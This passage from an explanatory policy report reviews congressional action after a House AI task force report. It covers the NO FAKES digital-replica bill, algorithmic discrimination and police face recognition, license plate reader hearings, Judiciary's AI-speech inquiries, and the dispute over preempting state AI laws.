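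The NO FAKES Act comes closest to the nationwide identity right that the task force suggested. Its sponsors introduced the current version on 20 May 2026, and Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts it as the fourth appearance of the proposal since a 2023 draft. The bill would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorize highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or likeness. They could sue people who make unauthorized replicas available to the public, as well as companies that distribute tools designed mainly to produce them.

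Many online services would also have to remove a replica after receiving a proper notice, or risk liability. Damages would start at $5,000 per work and could reach $750,000 per work for a service that makes no good-faith effort to comply. The bill excludes news, documentary, commentary, criticism, satire and parody.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill without opposition on 18 June 2026 (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The House version, H.R. 8915, went to the House Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, lists ten sponsors, including Lee and the TRAIN Act's two lead sponsors, Dean and Moran. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, noted on 22 June that the House committee had not yet taken up the bill.

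Issa is not among the ten sponsors, though he has worked on the problem. In late 2024 he introduced a narrower bill, the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act, which would have used trademark law and presumed that an unauthorized replica was likely to confuse the public. It expired a few weeks later. At his subcommittee's hearing on 30 June 2026, IPWatchdog quoted him as promising that "NO FAKES is going to move under my watch." He needed Jordan's help to keep that promise. His time leading the subcommittee ends in January, and the bill had no reported House markup by early December.

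### Consent, takedowns and free speech

The actor Sean Astin, president of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, argued for consent at the June hearing. He said in *Testimony of Sean Astin* that performers earn their living by licensing their voices and likenesses, yet have almost no power to stop a replica that uses both without permission. He described a performer who wakes up to find a convincing fake already circulating, and viewers who scroll on without learning that it is fake. He wanted every American, including teenagers and parents outside the entertainment business, to own their voice and likeness as property.

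Mohr's association also supports a federal right, but he asked the subcommittee to change the bill before advancing it. His best objection concerns mistaken takedowns. A person demanding removal would need only an ordinary or electronic signature, while a user asking for the material back would have to sign on paper in front of a notary. Users of many services, including most video-streaming services and app stores, would have no procedure for getting material restored. A company facing damages of up to $750,000 would have good reason to delete material without doing the legal analysis.

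The notice process weakens the bill's protection for satire. A comedian who posts a parody of a senator might win in court, but a platform could remove the video after the senator's notice, during the week when people want to watch it. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) calls the bill another layer of internet censorship that fails to target the real privacy harms of replicas. Three senators also raised First Amendment concerns at the Senate markup, though none opposed the bill. Congress could address much of this objection by dropping the notary rule and giving users of every covered service a way to have lawful material restored.

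Mohr's other requests would take more away from performers. He wanted federal law to replace state publicity rights for digital replicas, so that companies would have one set of rules. The bill instead preserves state laws that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects voices against AI imitation. Tennessee's singers would lose that protection if federal law overrode the act.

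He also wanted the bill to require proof of intent so that it would protect developers of general-purpose tools and people who create a lookalike by accident. The Senate Judiciary Committee has already added language on coincidental resemblance. Requiring intent in every case would go further and could excuse a company that carelessly released a recognizable copy of someone's voice. A clearer exemption for general-purpose tools would address the developers' main worry while taking less protection away from the people imitated.

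The property right Astin asked for is risky for performers because property can be sold, and a young actor has little power to refuse a studio that wants broad rights in a first contract. In July 2024 the Copyright Office recommended a federal replica law that would let people license their likeness but not sell the right to it outright.

Under the Senate bill, the right could last up to 70 years after death, and heirs could transfer it. Families have good reason to prevent fake performances by a dead relative, but a company that buys the right decades later mainly wants revenue. A much shorter term after death would still protect the performers and teenagers Astin described, and historians and filmmakers would need fewer permissions.

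## Civil rights, police use of AI and the dispute over state laws

The civil rights chapter of the task force's report concerns decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job and whom the police arrest. It recommended that the committees with jurisdiction examine how law enforcement agencies are adopting AI. Judiciary held a hearing on one police technology, license plate readers, but not until 2 December 2026, a month before the Congress ended. It had begun investigating much earlier whether the Biden administration pressed AI companies to censor speech.

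The report's only recommendation on preemption was to study it. Congress did not conduct the study and spent much of the next two years arguing about whether to block state AI laws.

### How automated decisions discriminate

A model trained on past decisions can learn the prejudice in them. In the 2010s, Amazon built an experimental tool to rate job applicants and trained it mostly on men's résumés. The model marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and Amazon abandoned the tool.

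Deleting race or sex from the data does not eliminate discrimination, because other facts can act as proxies for them. The task force gave zip codes as an example. Many American neighborhoods are still so segregated that an address reveals much about an applicant's race. If banks once lent little in Black neighborhoods, a model trained on their records may treat those zip codes as a sign of risk, though nobody at the bank intends it.

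Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification. A claim about a proxy usually depends on disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which weakened the report's approach of relying on existing regulators. Workers can still sue on their own because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, but a rejected applicant may never learn that a model was involved.

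The chapter uses three categories of bias from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Systemic bias comes from institutional practices, statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative data or faulty methods, and human bias comes from the people who design a system or interpret its results. All three can affect a single police face search. The mugshot database contains more people from heavily policed groups, the software may be less accurate on types of faces that were scarce in its training data, and the detective may trust the match too much.

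In 2019 NIST found that many face recognition algorithms wrongly matched Asian and Black faces at higher rates than white faces, often 10 to 100 times higher. The best algorithms showed much smaller differences, and the technology has improved since. But better software doesn't correct a skewed database or keep a detective from trusting a match too readily.

### The advice on decisions and policing

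The chapter makes five recommendations:

- Keep humans involved in highly consequential decisions so that they can find and correct an AI system's flaws.
- Have government agencies understand and guard against discriminatory uses of AI.
- Give sectoral regulators the tools and expertise to handle AI risks in their fields.
- Explore transparency for people affected by decisions made with AI.
- Support standards and technical evaluations that reduce flawed decisions.

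Notice would probably help individuals most, because people cannot contest a decision without knowing how it was made. Yet the task force only wanted Congress to explore notice. Human review is also weaker protection than it sounds, as the history of face recognition shows.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020 after software matched his old driver's license photo to blurry footage of a man stealing watches. They held him for about 30 hours. Before the arrest, investigators had shown his photo to a security contractor, who picked him out even though she had seen only the footage and not the theft itself. People had reviewed the match and missed the mistake. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face recognition match alone, which is a more definite rule than anything in the report.

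The chapter cites wrongful arrests of this kind, and the request to the committees is based on them, but none of the five recommendations mentions the police. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a bipartisan federal agency, had already concluded in September 2024 that federal oversight of face recognition lagged behind its use, so Congress had good reason to treat policing as a separate subject.

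### Reactions to the chapter

Civil rights groups welcomed the task force's account of the harms but wanted stronger remedies. The ACLU called the report an important step in recognizing discrimination by AI, particularly in police face recognition. In *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024), from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the group's president, Maya Wiley, said faulty AI had led to people being jailed for crimes they did not commit.

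Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, had spoken to the task force on a civil rights panel. In the reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected, he called on Congress to follow the report immediately with legislation like the AI Civil Rights Act, a Senate bill that would require independent audits of algorithms used in important decisions. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the report offered few meaningful policies and strongly favored adopting AI.

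Other readers liked the report's restraint. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, praised its reliance on sectoral regulators as practical and precise. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, approved of its focus on demonstrable harms and its rejection of a single rule for every use of AI.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted companies to assess an algorithm's effects before deploying it, while the task force mostly relied on regulators and courts to address harm afterward. Waiting is reasonable for a tool that recommends films but a poor approach to policing, because compensation cannot undo a night in jail and a defendant who never learns of a face search cannot challenge it.

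Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization, also warned that AI systems can develop arbitrary preferences unrelated to any historical prejudice. A hiring model might reject people for a formatting quirk. Anti-discrimination law offers little help if the quirk is not correlated with a protected trait, so notice and a chance to appeal would be useful even where a model treats every racial group alike.

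### Lieu's face recognition bill

Hearing notices and bill records show no Judiciary hearing or markup devoted to police face recognition in 2025 or 2026. Lieu introduced a bill on the subject, the Facial Recognition Act (H.R. 4695), on 23 July 2025, and the Speaker referred it to the Judiciary and Science Committees. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025) lists six Democratic sponsors, no Republicans and no action after the referral. One of the six, Yvette Clarke of New York, had served on the task force with Lieu.

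The bill also predates the report. The original version, described in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Representative Lieu Introduces Bill to Limit Law Enforcement Face Surveillance* (2022), would have required police to get a warrant before a face search and banned searches for immigration enforcement, during protests, and on body cameras or live video. The 2023 version limited warrants to cases with probable cause that the person had committed a serious violent felony, according to IAPP's *US lawmakers introduce bill to limit law enforcement's facial recognition use* (2023).

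*H.R. 4695* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) has section headings for search logs, audits, accuracy and bias tests, and notice, so it would turn several of the chapter's general recommendations into duties for police. Its warrant rule goes much further than the report, and police would object that face recognition is often most useful early in an investigation, when they have footage of a suspect but no name. A narrower bill could let police use a match as a lead but forbid arrests without independent evidence. Such a bill would have prevented Williams's arrest and might attract Republicans.

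Some Republicans have shared the concern. In 2019, Jordan, then the senior Republican on the House Oversight Committee, called for a pause on government use of face recognition. As chair of the Judiciary Committee, he could have given Lieu's bill a hearing.

In September 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat on Judiciary, and four other Democrats reintroduced a broader proposal (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). According to Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026), it would bar federal agencies from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance unless Congress explicitly authorized a system. With so little of the Congress left, the bill served mainly to set out a position for 2027.

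### License plate readers

The Judiciary Committee's December hearing was the closest it came to meeting the task force's request. A license plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate to text, and records the time and place. Police can check the plate against a list of stolen cars or search the records later to see where a car has been. Police have used these readers since the late 1990s. ACLU lawyer Chad Marlow attributed their recent spread to venture capital and AI (*Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, 2026).

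The constitutional dispute is over whether collecting many records of a car's movements amounts to a search. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and an officer who notes one license plate on a public road generally has not conducted a search. But in 2018 the Supreme Court held that police usually need a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history, because it reveals so much about a person's life. Shared records from enough cameras could reveal nearly as much about a driver.

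The House Judiciary Committee's *Surveillance Without Safeguards* (2026) announced a joint hearing of the crime and Constitution subcommittees on this question and on how well license plate readers fight crime. The notice did not mention AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee had held its own hearing ten weeks earlier, and its *Always Watching* (2026) used theph​rase "AI surveillance network" in its title to describe the camera company Flock's network.

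Chrisanna Elser, a Colorado woman whom police wrongly accused of theft, was one of the House witnesses. EPIC's *Watching the Watchers* blames a misidentification by the reader system, while the committee's notice calls her a victim of abuse by local police. These accounts suggest different remedies, because more accurate cameras would prevent misreadings, but only limits on the police would stop an officer from treating a car's presence near a crime as proof of guilt.

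EPIC concluded that Congress was ready to act on license plate readers. That was optimistic, since the hearing took place in the last weeks of a Congress and no markup followed. Still, the hearing examined police technology seriously and produced testimony the next committee could build on.

The crime subcommittee's July 2025 hearing on AI was mostly about criminals' use of the technology. The House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025) listed the "capabilities and limitations of law enforcement" among its subjects, but only as they related to police responses to AI-enabled crime. The ACLU's Cody Venzke warned in his testimony about the government's own AI, including a plan to combine Americans' data across federal agencies (ACLU, 2025).

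### Judiciary's inquiries into AI and speech

On 18 December 2024, the day after the task force published its report, Judiciary's Republican staff released an AI report they had prepared with the committee's select subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government. In it, they accused the Biden administration of trying to suppress speech by controlling AI, and they treated official calls to reduce bias and algorithmic discrimination as part of that effort.

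In March 2025 Jordan wrote to sixteen technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asking for their communications with the Biden administration about restricting AI content. All sixteen had signed the administration's voluntary commitments on AI safety, which also covered research on bias.

The legal concern behind the letters is sound. In May 2024 a unanimous Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. Officials may still try to persuade, and it can be hard to tell persuasion from coercion when they also regulate the company. Threats can be made privately, so asking for private correspondence was a sensible way to look for them.

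But this idea of civil liberties differs from the task force's. The task force wanted to protect individuals from unfair decisions by governments and companies that use AI, while Judiciary's staff wanted to protect companies and their users from government influence over what AI systems produce. Under the task force's approach, a regulator who asks a developer to test for racial bias is protecting civil rights, but the staff report treated such a regulator as a likely censor.

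Both can be right, depending on the system. A chatbot's answer about immigration is close to speech, and officials should not interfere with it. A tenant-screening score or a face match is a decision about a person, and testing it for bias does not censor anyone. The staff report's criticism of anti-bias work was too broad because it did not clearly distinguish between these uses. A consistent inquiry would also cover Trump's July 2025 order that federal agencies buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality, since that order also gives companies a financial reason to change their models' output.

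### Preemption and the case for state laws

The report's preemption chapter explained that Congress can displace state law in several ways. A federal floor sets minimum protections and lets states add more, while a ceiling forbids states from going further. Congress can also preempt state law on one subject and leave others alone. The chapter took no position on which to choose. It recommended a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI in different sectors.

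Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considered this the report's main failure. He told Iyer and Hendrix that the task force "completely punts" on the growing patchwork of state and local rules. Castro viewed the same chapter more favorably and thought it showed the benefits of a single national framework.

The case for a single national rule is that a company usually trains one model and offers it nationwide, so a strict law in a large state can become the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote for that state's legislators. Conflicting definitions and reporting duties also cost a start-up proportionately more than they cost Google.

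States answer that they have acted where Congress has not. An Illinois law in effect since January 2026 forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for race or other protected traits in AI-assisted employment decisions, and requires them to give notice when they use AI. Both provisions address concerns in the civil rights chapter. Maryland limits police use of face recognition to serious crimes and bars police from relying on a match alone to establish probable cause. Other states can see whether such rules work before Congress imposes a national rule.

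The argument for uniform rules is much stronger for training models than for using them. An employer in Illinois already follows Illinois employment law, and police departments answer to state and local governments. A sensible federal law would therefore preempt only state rules on how companies develop models, and only if it replaced them with similarly strong duties.

### The moratorium of 2025 and the draft of 2026

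The House first tried to bar states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, in a budget bill it passed by one vote on 22 May 2025. Issa, Cline and Lee voted for the bill and Lieu against it. Their votes are weak evidence of their views on AI, because the bill was mostly about taxes and spending. The moratorium came from the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Adams (2025) noted in *‘Threat Multiplier’* that states had already begun to regulate AI in the absence of federal rules.

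Issa's subcommittee held a hearing on the subject that September, called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The title signaled the majority's disapproval of California's laws. Thierer was among the witnesses. The hearing let supporters of preemption make their case in Judiciary, but the main proposals still came from outside the committee.

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had not served on the task force, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write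 existing federal AI programs into law.

The draft was a considerable improvement on the moratorium. Illinois's employment law, which governs the use of AI, would probably survive, but California's 2025 law requiring large developers to publish safety plans probably would not. Whether the bargain is a good one therefore depends on the federal safety duties that would replace California's law. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

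Lieu rejected the draft the same day. He helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, which said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be a basis for productive talks. The AFL-CIO and the ACLU also opposed the draft's preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Lieu told reporters that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency but that a bill needed real consensus. He promised Jeffries a Democratic framework by the end of the year.

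Republicans did not unite behind the draft either. Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups, but called the draft the best chance so far for significant federal action.

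The two men who had led the task force were now on opposite sides of the main AI bill in the House. Their agreement in 2024 had been easier to reach because the report left the question of preemption to a study. By late November, after his election as caucus chair, Lieu was pressing Congress to pass a separate bill before the session ended, which would create powers to shut down the most advanced AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
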